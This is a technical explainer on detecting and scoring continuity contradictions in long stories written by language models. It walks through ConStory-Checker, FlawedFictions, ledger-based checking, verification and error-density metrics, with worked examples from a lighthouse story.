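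An entailment classifier is still useful for this kind of screening. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a system for synthetic legal documents, the classifier selects pairs that it labels contradictory or that have uncertain results. A larger language model and human annotators then judge them.

Retrieval can fail when a premise and the passage that violates it are worded very differently. For example, "Iron floats in these waters" may not be among the nearest neighbours of "The anchor was gone in a moment". A detector can instead collect passages by the kind of fact they state.

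### ConStory-Checker on the lighthouse story

Li and colleagues take this approach in ConStory-Checker, the detector they built for ConStory-Bench. They describe four stages:

1. **Extraction.** The judge model reads the story once for each of the five error categories, with a list of things to look for. If each reading picked out 40 passages, there would be 780 pairs per category and 3,900 altogether, instead of 179,700.
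2. **Pairing.** The judge compares the extracted passages and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. **Evidence chain.** For each contradiction, it records its reasoning, the quoted passages with their positions, and the type of error.
4. **Report.** The results go into a structured file that a program can read.

Here is what the entry for the key might look like, using the field names from the published prompts and invented chapter numbers.

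```
{ "fact_quote": "Ines unlocked the lamp room with the brass key.",
  "location": "Chapter 4, paragraph 2",
  "contradiction_pair": "The key slipped into the sea.",
  "contradiction_location": "Chapter 3, paragraph 9",
  "error_element": "location of the brass key",
  "error_category": "simultaneity_paradox",
  "context": "The only key is on the sea floor, and nobody
              has recovered it." }
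```

The published prompts seem to combine the first three stages, because a single answer to each one must include both quotations, the error type and an explanation. Checking a story therefore takes about five calls to the judge, each with the whole story as input.

The timeline reading checks for objects in several places at once, so it should catch the key. The characterization reading checks for characters who know things they couldn't have learned, so it should pair Tomas's letter with the candle he lights for his dead mother. The world-building reading should pair the sinking anchor with "Iron floats in these waters". The contradiction about the boat is the most likely to go unnoticed, because the timeline prompt focuses on conflicting dates and durations, and the story gives only a rule and one date.

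The lie would probably cause a false alarm, because the characterization prompt also covers characters who forget established relationships and none of the five prompts makes an exception for lies.

One error can also produce several alarms, especially if it fits more than one subtype, as the error about the key does. When Wan and Chen planted contradictions in stories and used an adapted version of these prompts, the judge assigned each contradiction to about four subtypes on average. A checker should merge alarms that quote the same passages before counting them.

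The two quotations also need a fixed order. In Li and colleagues' sample entries, the first quotation is sometimes the earlier passage and sometimes the later one. Wan and Chen's version requires the main quotation to be the later passage, which fits the convention that the earlier passage sets the premise.

### Reading the whole story or part of it

A judge can also look for every kind of contradiction in a single reading. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) contains a complete prompt for this. The prompt defines a continuity error, and the judge answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the judge must also give the lines that introduce the error and the earlier lines they contradict. This takes one model call and is a sensible first check on a short story.

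Judges tend to leave errors out of their reports on long texts, which helps explain why the error rates Wan and Chen first measured fell as stories got longer. Their judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and only 9.3 in stories five times as long.

Distance alone doesn't seem to stop a strong judge from finding contradictions. Wan and Chen planted 120 explicit contradictions, some with the conflicting statements about 101,000 words apart, and the judge reported all of them when asked to list errors only in the last part of the story. These statements were conspicuous, though, so distance could still make subtler contradictions harder to find.

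Whole-text prompts can also produce far too many false alarms. Sami and colleagues gave each policy document to two other models and asked them to list all its contradictions. The models found over 90% of the planted contradictions but raised seven or eight false alarms for each real one.

Cutting a long story into windows and checking each one separately would miss many contradictions, because the conflicting passages would fall in different windows. Li and colleagues measured the distance from a fact to its contradiction as a share of the story's length. The average was 31% for geographical contradictions and 4.7% for confusions of perspective, or about 2,800 and 420 words in a 9,000-word story. Windows of 2,000 words would catch many slips from "I" to "she" but miss a typical geographical contradiction, such as a tower that moves from the north cliff to the south.

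Wan and Chen let the judge read everything up to the end of the window but report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages is inside the window. They insert a marker where the window begins. They check only about the final 10,000 words, since they want an error rate rather than a full list of errors. To cover a 100,000-word story with ten such windows, the judge would have to read 10,000 words, then 20,000, and so on up to 100,000. The table compares this method with the alternatives for one error category.

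| Method for a 100,000-word story | Words read | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story at once | 100,000 | Errors the judge leaves off its list |
| Ten separate windows | 100,000 | Contradictions between windows |
| Every pair of those windows | 900,000 | Contradictions that need passages from three windows |
| Each window with all the earlier text | 550,000 | Subtle conflicts with distant passages |

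A small mistake in the judge's instructions can greatly reduce the share of errors it finds. Wan and Chen compared two runs on 20 stories of about 10,000 words, one in which they had left out the marker and one in which they included it. Without the marker, the judge had instructions it couldn't follow, and it found about 38% of the confirmed errors that turned up in either run, compared with about 91% when the marker was included.

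Another way to get a fuller list is to ask the model repeatedly. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delete the sentences that a model flags, give it the shortened document and repeat until it finds nothing more. A final call filters the collected sentences. This recovered evidence better than asking once, but their documents averaged 37.5 sentences and their models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, so it is hard to know how well the method would work on a novel with a current model.

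In a story, it would be safer to delete only the later passage of each pair. If the checker also deleted the sentence in which Ines loses the key, the judge could not detect the contradiction the next time she used it. Another drawback of the filter that Tan and colleagues preferred is that it must return at least one sentence, so it can't clear a consistent story that the first reading wrongly flagged.

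### Checking each scene against a ledger

With a ledger, the checker compares each scene in turn with the entries that hold at that point. The work grows roughly in proportion to the story's length if the number of relevant entries per scene stays about the same. This comparison also catches changes that the story doesn't explain. For example, in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark of interactive stories, the established facts include a fully inflated raft, which the narrator later describes as deflated although nothing has happened to it.

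ConWriter expresses this comparison as a score. Li, Yang and colleagues add up four kinds of violation:

*V* = *V*<sub>pre</sub> + *V*<sub>post</sub> + *V*<sub>forbid</sub> + *V*<sub>facet</sub>

The first three terms cover ConWriter's three lists of conditions, and the last covers its broader categories. ConWriter accepts a scene when *V* = 0. A checker for finished stories can drop *V*<sub>post</sub> because it has no plan for what each scene should change.

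The formula for the first term, the preconditions, counts each condition that the memory supports and the scene does not entail. That includes conditions the scene never mentions. If Ines trims the lamp and the scene leaves out how she got in, the formula would count a violation even when the ledger records that she has the key. Natural language inference would label this condition neutral, because the scene neither entails nor contradicts it. Li, Yang and colleagues describe the term as counting contradictions, so they presumably intend to test whether the scene entails that the condition is false.

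The cost of keeping a ledger depends on how detailed it is. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Wan and Chen's system wrote a 100,000-word story and kept its JSON state in 259 calls for $1.32, about the same as the $1.39 it cost to write with a running summary. NarraWorld, which records far more detail, needed about 200 calls for a story less than a tenth as long. Even a detailed ledger can't be used to find contradictions with facts that nobody recorded.

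### Contradictions that need several premises

A detector that compares sentences in pairs, however accurate, will miss a contradiction that only appears when three sentences are combined. Suppose chapter one describes an iron anchor, chapter two says that iron floats, and in chapter five the anchor sinks. Any two of these statements are compatible. An iron anchor can sink if iron doesn't float, and a brass anchor can sink even if iron floats. Checking every group of three isn't practical, since 600 sentences have about 35.8 million such groups.

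A contradiction can also involve more than three statements. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a contradiction can depend on every statement in a set. For example, a map is impossible if the lighthouse is north of the harbour, the harbour is north of the chapel, and the chapel is north of the lighthouse. Removing any one of these statements makes the map possible again, and the circle can be extended to any number of places.

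Their method starts by asking a language model whether the whole set of statements is consistent. If it isn't, the method splits the set in half and tests each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve statements from both, so the method keeps one half as background while it narrows down the other, then does the reverse. It ends with a minimal group of conflicting statements, meaning that removing any one of them would resolve the conflict.

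The number of questions grows in proportion to *k* log *N*, where *k* is the size of the conflicting group and *N* is the number of statements. For a group of three among 30 statements, *k* log₂ *N* is about 15, though the number of questions could be a few times that. By comparison, the same 30 statements contain 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

A story checker could apply this to the ledger entries that hold during a scene, together with what the scene itself asserts.

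It isn't yet clear how much the method helps with larger groups of conflicting statements. In one of He and colleagues' tests, based on a fact-checking dataset called VitaminC, every planted conflict was between two statements. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 97% of the valid statements with their method and 57% when simply told to pick out the largest consistent set. In a second test, based on the dataset FEVER, conflicts could involve more than two statements. The simple request worked slightly better for Opus 4.6 (98% against 96%), but the method improved the overall scores of the other six models.

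### Verifying each alarm

A second model can check the possible contradictions any of these detectors flag. Sami and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge each of the 490 pairs left after screening. Given only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. Given the five clauses on either side of each as well, it confirmed 76 and raised 5 false alarms. In the university's regulations, it confirmed 43 of 50 with or without the surrounding clauses, but including them cut the false alarms from 29 to 6. The nearby text often contained an exception that resolved the apparent conflict.

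These counts somewhat understate the false alarms, because Sami and colleagues didn't count pairs in which the system matched a planted clause with the wrong partner. Before verification, 184 of the 490 pairs were of this kind. The system also found real contradictions that nobody had planted. Five remained after four models voted and people checked the sources. In one of them, two university policies required differently named forms for the same discrimination report.

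Verification takes little compute because each call contains only a short extract. With ten requests running at once, GPT-5.1 judged all 490 pairs in 73 seconds. But a verifier can't find anything the first detector missed, and it sometimes rejects real errors. Of the 24 planted contradictions that CLASH missed in the local government's policies, GPT-5.1 rejected 16, usually because it classified the two clauses as applying to different situations. A story verifier could similarly reject a real contradiction by treating it as a change that happened between two scenes.

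Giving the verifier search tools made its results worse. Sami and colleagues suggest that the verifier found unrelated material and used it to explain away contradictions. This would be a particular danger with fiction, because it is always possible to imagine an event that resolves a contradiction, such as a diver recovering a key lost underwater.

For stories, five sentences of context on either side won't always be enough. Ines might drop the key in chapter three, recover it in chapter six and use it in chapter nine. A verifier given only the scenes from chapters three and nine will wrongly confirm a contradiction. It should also get every passage in between that mentions the key. A ledger with source quotations makes these passages easy to find.

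### Choosing a method

For a story of up to about 10,000 words, it is usually best to have a strong judge read the whole text once for each error category and then check each reported contradiction in context. This takes five long calls, plus a short one for each reported contradiction. If the budget allows only one call, a single yes-or-no prompt will do as a first check, but a story that passes may still contain contradictions.

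For a story of 10,000 to 100,000 words, the choice of method depends on whether the goal is to estimate the rate of contradictions or to list them all. To estimate the rate, it is enough to check the last 10,000 words against everything before them. A full list requires checking every part of the story this way, which gets expensive because the judge rereads the earlier text each time. A ledger of the story's facts is better if the story doesn't fit in the judge's context window, or if someone will check it again after each revision. It also suits stories with many rules and dates, since ordinary code can work out details such as when a boat is due.

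Anyone who plans to correct an author or publish a score should require quotations of both conflicting passages for every reported contradiction. A program can confirm that the quotations occur in the story, allowing for small copying errors, and a person can then read the two passages and what happens between them. When there are hundreds of stories and little money, entailment or retrieval can select the pairs to check, as long as a model given the context makes the final decision.

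## Testing the detector with planted errors

A person can check the errors a detector reports by reading the passages it quotes, but this doesn't reveal the errors it missed. Counting those requires a complete list of the errors in the story, and human readers miss errors too. The usual solution is to add contradictions to a story on purpose and count how many the detector finds.

Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. Suppose a detector reads the lighthouse story and flags the key, the anchor and the lie. Two of its three alarms are right, so its precision is 0.67. It found two of the four violations and missed the boat and the letter, so its recall is 0.50. The F1 score combines both:

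F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is 0.57. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector can't score well by flagging every sentence (perfect recall, very low precision) or by reporting only the one error it detects with high confidence.

### Planting an error step by step

Sclar and colleagues built FlawedFictionsMaker, which plants errors in human-written stories by taking a fact from the beginning of a story and reversing it in the rest. Here is how it could produce the sinking anchor from a version of the lighthouse story in which the anchor floats as it should.

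1. A language model divides the story into three acts. The first introduces the characters and the setting, the second develops the conflict and the third resolves it.
2. The model lists the facts that the first act establishes, such as "Ines keeps a lighthouse", "iron floats" and "Tomas owns a red scarf". It scores each from 1 to 4 for how much it matters later, and the method keeps only facts that score 2 or 3. Reversing the scarf would change nothing in the later acts, and without a lighthouse keeper there would be no story left.
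3. The model rewrites the whole story with one fact negated. If iron sinks, the anchor that Tomas towed ashore in act two now goes to the bottom, and he has to dive for it.
4. The method joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The story now establishes that iron floats, and later its anchor sinks.
5. An automatic filter discards the story if the rewriting left either later act unchanged or made more than five changes. A model then sees the story with the changed lines marked and answers five times whether they create a continuity error. The story survives if at least four answers are yes.
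6. At least three people read the story and the proposed error, and the majority decides whether it is genuine.

The last two steps are necessary because reversing a fact doesn't always create a contradiction. Suppose the method reverses "Ines carries the key", so that Tomas carries it in the rewritten acts. Joined to the original first act, this reads as if Ines gave him the key at some point, which is a state change and not an error. About 300 altered stories passed the automatic filter and went to human readers. Even with the changed lines marked, the readers accepted only 207 as having convincing errors and rejected nearly a third.

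One real example is a sketch about refugees in Flanders. It opens on an October afternoon, but in the altered part the refugees plod through morning mist under blooming branches.

The method only reverses facts from act one, so it can't plant every kind of error. For example, it couldn't produce the error with the brass key if Ines dropped the key in act two.

### What FlawedFictions measured

The FlawedFictions benchmark combines the 207 altered stories with 207 unaltered ones, for a total of 414. Most are fairy tales, myths or legends, and the average story is about 730 words long. In the classification task, a model answers whether the story contains a continuity error. In the localization task, it must also pick out the sentences that contain the error and the earlier sentences they contradict. It gets credit if each selection includes at least one correct sentence, or if it correctly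 says that a story has no error. Because half the stories are unaltered, a program that always answers "no error" scores 0.50 on both tasks.

Sclar and colleagues also made a set of 200 longer stories, of 1,200 to 4,000 words. The table shows some of their results. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model of late 2026 can do.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Localization | Accuracy, longer stories | Localization, longer stories |
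|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a verifier | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
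| English students | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.68 | – | – |

The entailment classifier compared every pair of sentences and flagged a "contradiction" in almost every story, whether or not the story contained a planted error. The sentences it flagged were almost never the ones with the planted error.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as accurate as the students, nine undergraduate English majors, but it made different mistakes. The precision and recall figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 31% of the unaltered stories and the students about 12%, but the students missed more of the real errors. The students judged only 50 of the stories, so their score could easily be ten points off in either direction.

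Half the stories in the benchmark contain an error, so a detector that flags many stories has higher precision there than it would on texts where errors are rarer. If only one story in ten had an error and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved the same way, just 23% of the stories it flagged would contain one.

A model can also correctly answer "yes" by luck, without finding the planted error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 83% of the altered stories but located the planted error in only 64%. In the altered tale about Halvor and the trolls, for example, the planted error is that the trolls can't find their usual feast, although the household has just laid it out for them. With a verifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed this and reported Halvor's bluff about the cat instead. That answer counts as correct in the classification task but as a failure in the localization task, so localization is the better score to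 use when both are available.

On the longer stories, nearly all the models did about as well as guessing. The best, o1, scored 0.53 for localization, barely more than the program that always answers "no error".

Longer reasoning helped little. When Sclar and colleagues raised o1's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy slipped from 0.71 to 0.69. o3-mini's average reasoning grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000. Its accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63, but its localization score fell from 0.52 to 0.47, so it was answering "yes" more often without finding the error. The researchers noticed that reasoning models tended to settle on one wrong candidate for the error and keep analyzing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception. When it reasoned first, its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.73 and its localization score from 0.55 to 0.66, but it still did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet,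 which wrote about a tenth as much.

### A small model that scores 94%

Later runs on FlawedFictions look far better. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on part of the benchmark by rewarding correct yes-or-no answers. On stories held out from training, its accuracy rose from 57% to 89%. The best variant reached 94% with answers of about six tokens. The held-out set has about 62 stories, so 94% means about 58 correct answers.

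This is well above the students' 76%, and it would be surprising if so small a model were that much better at following a story. It may instead have learned to recognize inserted text. In several of the examples that Sclar and colleagues print, the error is a clause added to the end of an older sentence, in noticeably more modern prose. A passage about Sir Launcelot, whom the story has praised for his courtesy, ends by blaming tensions at court partly on his "aloof demeanor". A classifier could learn to spot such additions without using anything the story said earlier about Launcelot. The experiment didn't include the localization task, which would have helped to show what the model had learned.

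Testing a detector on consistent stories that a model has also edited can rule out this shortcut. Sclar and colleagues made two such sets, mainly because they worried that models might recognize a famous tale as unaltered. One set uses the complete rewritten stories from step 3, in which the reversed fact holds from the beginning. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well on these as on the original tales, so they probably weren't relying on memory or on signs of editing. The other set keeps the planted contradiction and adds a passage that explains it. Both models did much worse on this set. Nobody checked that the added explanations worked, so some of these stories may still contain errors, but a useful detector has to recognize when a contradiction has been explained.

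### What models flag wrongly and what people miss

Many of the models' false alarms came from misjudging characters. In one tale, a merchant promises a poor woman many days' food in exchange for a pearl, and the narrator then says he never kept his word. GPT-4o reported that his cheating contradicted his generous offer. This is the same mistake as taking Halvor's bluff, or Ines's lie to the visitor, at face value.

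Other false alarms occurred when the models lost track of characters or their movements. In another tale, a widow has lost her husband and seven sons and lives with her daughter and a young son. GPT-4o treated all her sons as lost, so it flagged an error when the boy grew up. In a ghost story, a man named Palmer fails to meet his friends at the house of one of them, and his footprints in the snow later lead from his lodging straight to the haunted house. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged an error because the tracks didn't go to the friend's house first, but Palmer never went there.

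Models also misapplied genre conventions, as with the talking dog Kulloo's return from the dead. They also took rules too literally. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a contradiction when a character said he would not try on any suit more than once and then tried on several different suits.

Some apparent false alarms were correct, because old tales contain real contradictions too. Sclar and colleagues showed human readers the errors that models had reported in unaltered stories. A majority accepted 8 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37 and 4 of o3-mini's 17, but only 3 of GPT-4o's 37. The benchmark's final scores exclude these cases, but most tests with planted errors have no such check, so they count a correct report of an error that wasn't planted as a false alarm.

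People tended to overlook details, which Sclar and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory, but they rarely made the models' mistakes of interpretation. A human reader would probably understand at once why Ines lies to the visitor but never work out which day the boat is due. The students missed the error in 36% of the altered stories, although the stories were only a few pages long and the students were paid $5 per story, with a bonus for high accuracy.

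### ConStory-Checker and the two novelists

The stories in FlawedFictions are fairly short and have at most one planted error each. Li and colleagues tested ConStory-Checker on material closer to its intended use. They used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking to produce 200 stories with a total of 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each of their five categories. Two professional web novelists also looked for the errors after studying the same list of categories. The table gives ConStory-Checker's results and the averages for the two novelists.

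| Category | Checker, precision | Checker, recall | Writers, precision | Writers, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Factual and detail consistency | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Timeline and plot logic | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| World-building and setting | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Narrative and style | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| All | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

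The checker's overall F1 was 0.678. Li and colleagues report in the text that the writers had an F1 of 0.281 and found 171 errors, but their table gives averages of 0.229 and 138.5 errors. The higher figures may belong to the better of the two writers, in which case the other found 106 errors.

The checker does worst on style errors, which don't count as broken premises. Excluding them leaves its precision at about 0.88 and raises its recall to 0.60.

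Li and colleagues conclude that automatic checking is more thorough and reliable than human judgement. The test doesn't support so general a claim, because the novelists had very little time. They finished all 200 stories within two days, for one dollar per story. Two eight-hour days allow less than five minutes per story, including the time to copy out both passages of every error and explain it. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 1,200 words in that time. If the stories were anywhere near the 8,000 words that ConStory-Bench asks for, the novelists can only have skimmed them, and their recall of 0.14 is to be expected. The students in the FlawedFictions study had about 15 minutes for a story of some 730 words, and they found the error in 64% of the altered stories. The test does show that the checker finds more errors than low-paid, hurried annotators, which is useful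 to know if those are the alternative.

The choice of errors also favored the checker. The planted errors came from the same list of categories as the instructions in its prompts, so the test included few kinds of error that the prompts didn't cover.

A model that writes 200 stories will make some contradictions by accident, and the list of right answers omits them. If the checker reported one, it counted as a false alarm, so the checker's true precision may be higher than 0.884. Its true recall may be higher too, because some of the planted errors may not be real contradictions. Li and colleagues don't mention having people check them, and in FlawedFictions people rejected nearly a third. If 300 of the 1,000 weren't real contradictions and the checker rightly ignored them all, its recall would be 550 out of 700, or 0.79.

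### Correcting a count

Precision and recall make it possible to estimate how many errors a set of stories really contains. Suppose a detector reports *D* errors per story. If its precision is *P*, then *D* × *P* of these are real. If its recall is *R*, they are only a fraction *R* of all the real errors, so the estimated total is

*N* = *D* × *P* / *R*

ConStory-Checker reported an average of 0.37 errors per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Multiplying that by the checker's precision in the planted test (0.884) and dividing by its recall (0.550) gives an estimate of about 0.59 errors per story.

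The formula implicitly makes the strong assumption that any set of stories has the same ratio of real errors to alarms as the planted test. In that test, there were 1,000 errors, and the checker raised 622 alarms, 550 of them right. Precision divided by recall is therefore (550/622) / (550/1,000). The 550 cancels out, which leaves 1,000/622, or 1.61 real errors for every alarm.

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of 0.59. One is that the mix of errors differs from the planted set. Most of the errors the checker reported in Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories concerned facts and timelines, which it misses less often than errors of style. Correcting for missed errors separately in each category lowers the estimate to about 0.52.

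False alarms are a bigger problem. The checker raised 72 of them in the 200 test stories, which hardly affected precision because each story had five planted errors. But that is 0.36 false alarms per story, and the checker reported only 0.37 errors per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it raises false alarms at the same rate in Claude's stories, nearly all of those reports are wrong, and the real rate is about 0.02 errors per story.

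The truth is probably less extreme. The checker reported only 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5-Reasoning, whose stories are about equally long, so it raised at most 0.09 false alarms per story there. If the same limit holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its stories contain at least (0.37 − 0.09) / 0.55, or 0.51, real errors on average. But nobody has measured the false-alarm rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate may well vary with the model's prose.

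The few checks on natural errors suggest that precision is much lower than 0.884. For *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, two people read 36 model-written stories in full and marked which of 19 subtypes of error each one contained. An automatic judge using the same categories correctly flagged four errors, raised four false alarms and missed one error, for a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.80. With these values, the 0.37 becomes 0.23, so the correction lowers the count instead of raising it. This is weak evidence, because four correct alarms out of eight are compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.84.

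Even the human answers in that study are uncertain. Both readers marked the same subtype in the same story seven times, and only one of them marked it in 11 other cases. After a coordinator settled the disagreements, only five errors remained in total, so at least two that both readers had marked must have been removed.

The sample detections that Li and colleagues present as successes also raise doubts, because three of the five look like false alarms, at least without the rest of the story. In one, a narrator says he has been hitchhiking since he was 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has done it for about six years. The checker took the first remark to mean ten years of hitchhiking, but it only dates the start to about 1990, so the two remarks agree if the scene takes place in 1996. In another, the narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house and recalls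 a night when it was full of life, which is no contradiction if the building fell into ruin afterwards. A third is supposed to show a shift from third person to first, but the "third-person" sentence only says that the cabin trembled under a man's grief, which a first-person narrator could also say.

Recall may not carry over to natural errors either, because planted errors can be much easier to find. Wan and Chen found that their judge lost no recall even in 100,000-word stories, but they tested it with explicit contradictions. Their result doesn't show how often a detector would notice a less explicit error, such as a boat coming on the wrong day. If natural errors are subtler than planted ones, recall on them is lower than the test suggests, and the corrected error count is too low.

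A better estimate requires people to read some of the stories being measured. They can estimate precision directly by checking a random sample of the alarms. To estimate recall, they can plant errors of varying subtlety in stories by the same model, confirm that each error is genuine, and read a few unaltered stories carefully in full. Anyone comparing several models should repeat these checks for each one, because multiplying every model's count by the same 1.61 doesn't change their ranking.

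## Scoring the stories that models write

To turn a list of detected errors into a score, researchers must decide which stories to collect and how to weigh errors against story length. ConStory-Bench is the best test to examine closely because several later projects reuse its prompts and error categories.

Li and colleagues drew its 2,000 prompts from seven public collections of stories and writing requests. They assigned each story to one of four tasks, and OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote it as a request for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The 751 generation prompts give a minimal setup, such as a dog with chronic pancreatitis who has to give up table scraps. The 432 continuation prompts supply an opening to extend. The 422 expansion prompts supply a short but fairly complete plot, such as a pizza-shop manager in Alaska who meets a moose on a late delivery. The 395 completion prompts fix the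 beginning and the end. A completion prompt for the lighthouse story might open with Ines wearing the key and end with her lighting the lamp, which would test whether the middle stays consistent about where the key is.

The same model, o4-mini, then judges every story using the ConStory-Checker instructions.

### Error density and group rank

Error density is the number of detected errors per 10,000 words. For a story with *e* errors and *w* words,

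density = *e* / (*w* / 10,000)

The four violations in the lighthouse story would give a density of 5 if the story had 8,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories, so a short story counts as much as a long one. A single error in a 500-word story gives a density of 20, which can outweigh many long stories with no errors. The alternative is to divide a model's total errors by its total words. Li and colleagues define the score as an average but calculate their own example from totals. The five stories in the example have 6 errors in 32,800 words, which gives 1.83, whereas averaging the five densities gives 1.43.

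Density can't distinguish a flawless story of 8,000 words from a flawless one of 800. Li and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the group relative rank. It gives each story a quality score,

*Q* = *w* / (1 + *e*)

then ranks all the models' stories for the same prompt by *Q* and averages each model's ranks over the prompts. A low average is good. Comparing stories written for the same prompt also allows for the fact that some prompts are harder than others.

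The two measures can disagree about which story is better:

| Story | Words | Errors | Density (lower is better) | Quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 9,000 | 2 | 2.22 | 3,000 |
| Shorter | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

The longer story scores better than the shorter one by rank but worse by density. Neither result is obviously wrong if the prompt asked for 9,000 words, but only density measures consistency by itself.

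### Results

The table shows some of the main results. The models that wrote the stories date from 2025 or earlier. The third column is total errors divided by total words, calculated here from the published averages.

| System | Density | Total errors per 10,000 words | Group rank | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 0.10 | 3.05 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.29 | 7.79 | 5,584 |
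| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.41 | 4.90 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 (open) | 0.528 | 0.36 | 8.45 | 4,949 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 0.537 | 0.43 | 6.39 | 6,237 |
| LongWriter-Zero (trained for long texts) | 0.669 | 0.40 | 5.45 | 13,393 |
| SuperWriter (agent system) | 0.674 | 0.63 | 7.97 | 6,036 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.73 | 17.59 | 1,241 |
| DOME (agent system) | 1.033 | 1.00 | 6.94 | 8,399 |

GPT-5 does best on every measure of errors, and its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be chance. The judge reported roughly 180 errors in GPT-5's stories and 740 in Claude's, with about 2,000 stories each. The order from third place to sixth is much less certain. Claude does slightly better than GLM-4.6 on average error density but worse on total errors, and LongWriter-Zero does much worse than Claude on average density but about the same on total errors.

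The two agent systems, which plan and write in several steps, both scored below the best single models. To tell whether the extra steps help, we would need scores for the same underlying models without them.

Group rank mainly measures how much a model writes. DOME has more than three times Gemini's error density but a better group rank, because its stories are about 50% longer. Across the 21 systems in the main results, group rank has a rank correlation of 0.97 with average length (1 would mean identical orders), but only 0.80 with error density. Length matters this much because most stories have no detected errors, and for those *Q* is the number of words. GPT-5, for example, averages 0.09 errors per story, so at least 91% of its stories have none.

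Factual details and timelines account for most of the errors, including about 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Most models did worst on generation prompts, where Claude's error density was 0.67, compared with 0.39 to 0.50 on the other three tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that open-ended writing is hardest because the model starts without prior context. GPT-5 instead did worst on completion prompts, which require the story to reach a fixed ending.

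### Newer models

Li and colleagues' leaderboard is dated 5 March 2026, so it predates the strongest current models. Two later studies used some of the same prompts with newer models. The ConWriter experiments kept o4-mini as the judge, and GPT-5.4-nano had densities between 0 and 0.25 when writing directly. That is about as good as GPT-5, but the result comes from only 20 prompts at each length.

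Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 100 of the generation prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4 when writing directly, nearly 50 times GPT-5's score in the original test (higher is worse). Most of the difference probably comes from the judge and its instructions, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about nine times as high in this study as in the ConWriter experiments. Scores from different judges aren't on the same scale, so a 2026 model's density means little unless the same judge has also scored older models.

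Scores also depend on the counting rule. Luna's density rose from 5.4 to 8.0 when Wan and Chen counted every reported contradiction instead of the number of error subtypes in each story.

### How errors grow with length

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to a story's length. This justifies dividing by length, because error density then stays about the same for short and long stories. They report a correlation between length and errors of 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and they describe DeepSeek's errors as depending more strongly on length. But a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. The 0.973 almost certainly comes from averages over groups of stories of similar length, since DeepSeek averaged only 0.15 errors per story.

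Proportional growth is slightly surprising, because each new sentence has more earlier text to contradict. Suppose every sentence had the same small chance of contradicting each earlier sentence. An average sentence has 5,000 words before it in a 10,000-word story, and 95,000 in the last 10,000 words of a 100,000-word story. Errors would therefore be 19 times as dense in those last 10,000 words as in the shorter story.

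Wan and Chen's measurements allow a check because they cover only about the last 10,000 words of each long story. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words in stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote chapter by chapter from a running summary. It leaves out abandoned plot threads, which Wan and Chen's judge counted over the whole story.

| Story length | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
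| Contradictions per 10,000 words | 8.5 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.6 |

The rate rises by a quarter, mostly between 10,000 and 20,000 words. One likely reason it doesn't rise more is that a new scene involves only a few of the story's facts, however many there are. For example, the colour of a visitor's coat in chapter two rarely matters in chapter thirty. The true rise may be somewhat steeper if the judge misses subtle conflicts with distant passages.

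### Where errors occur and which occur together

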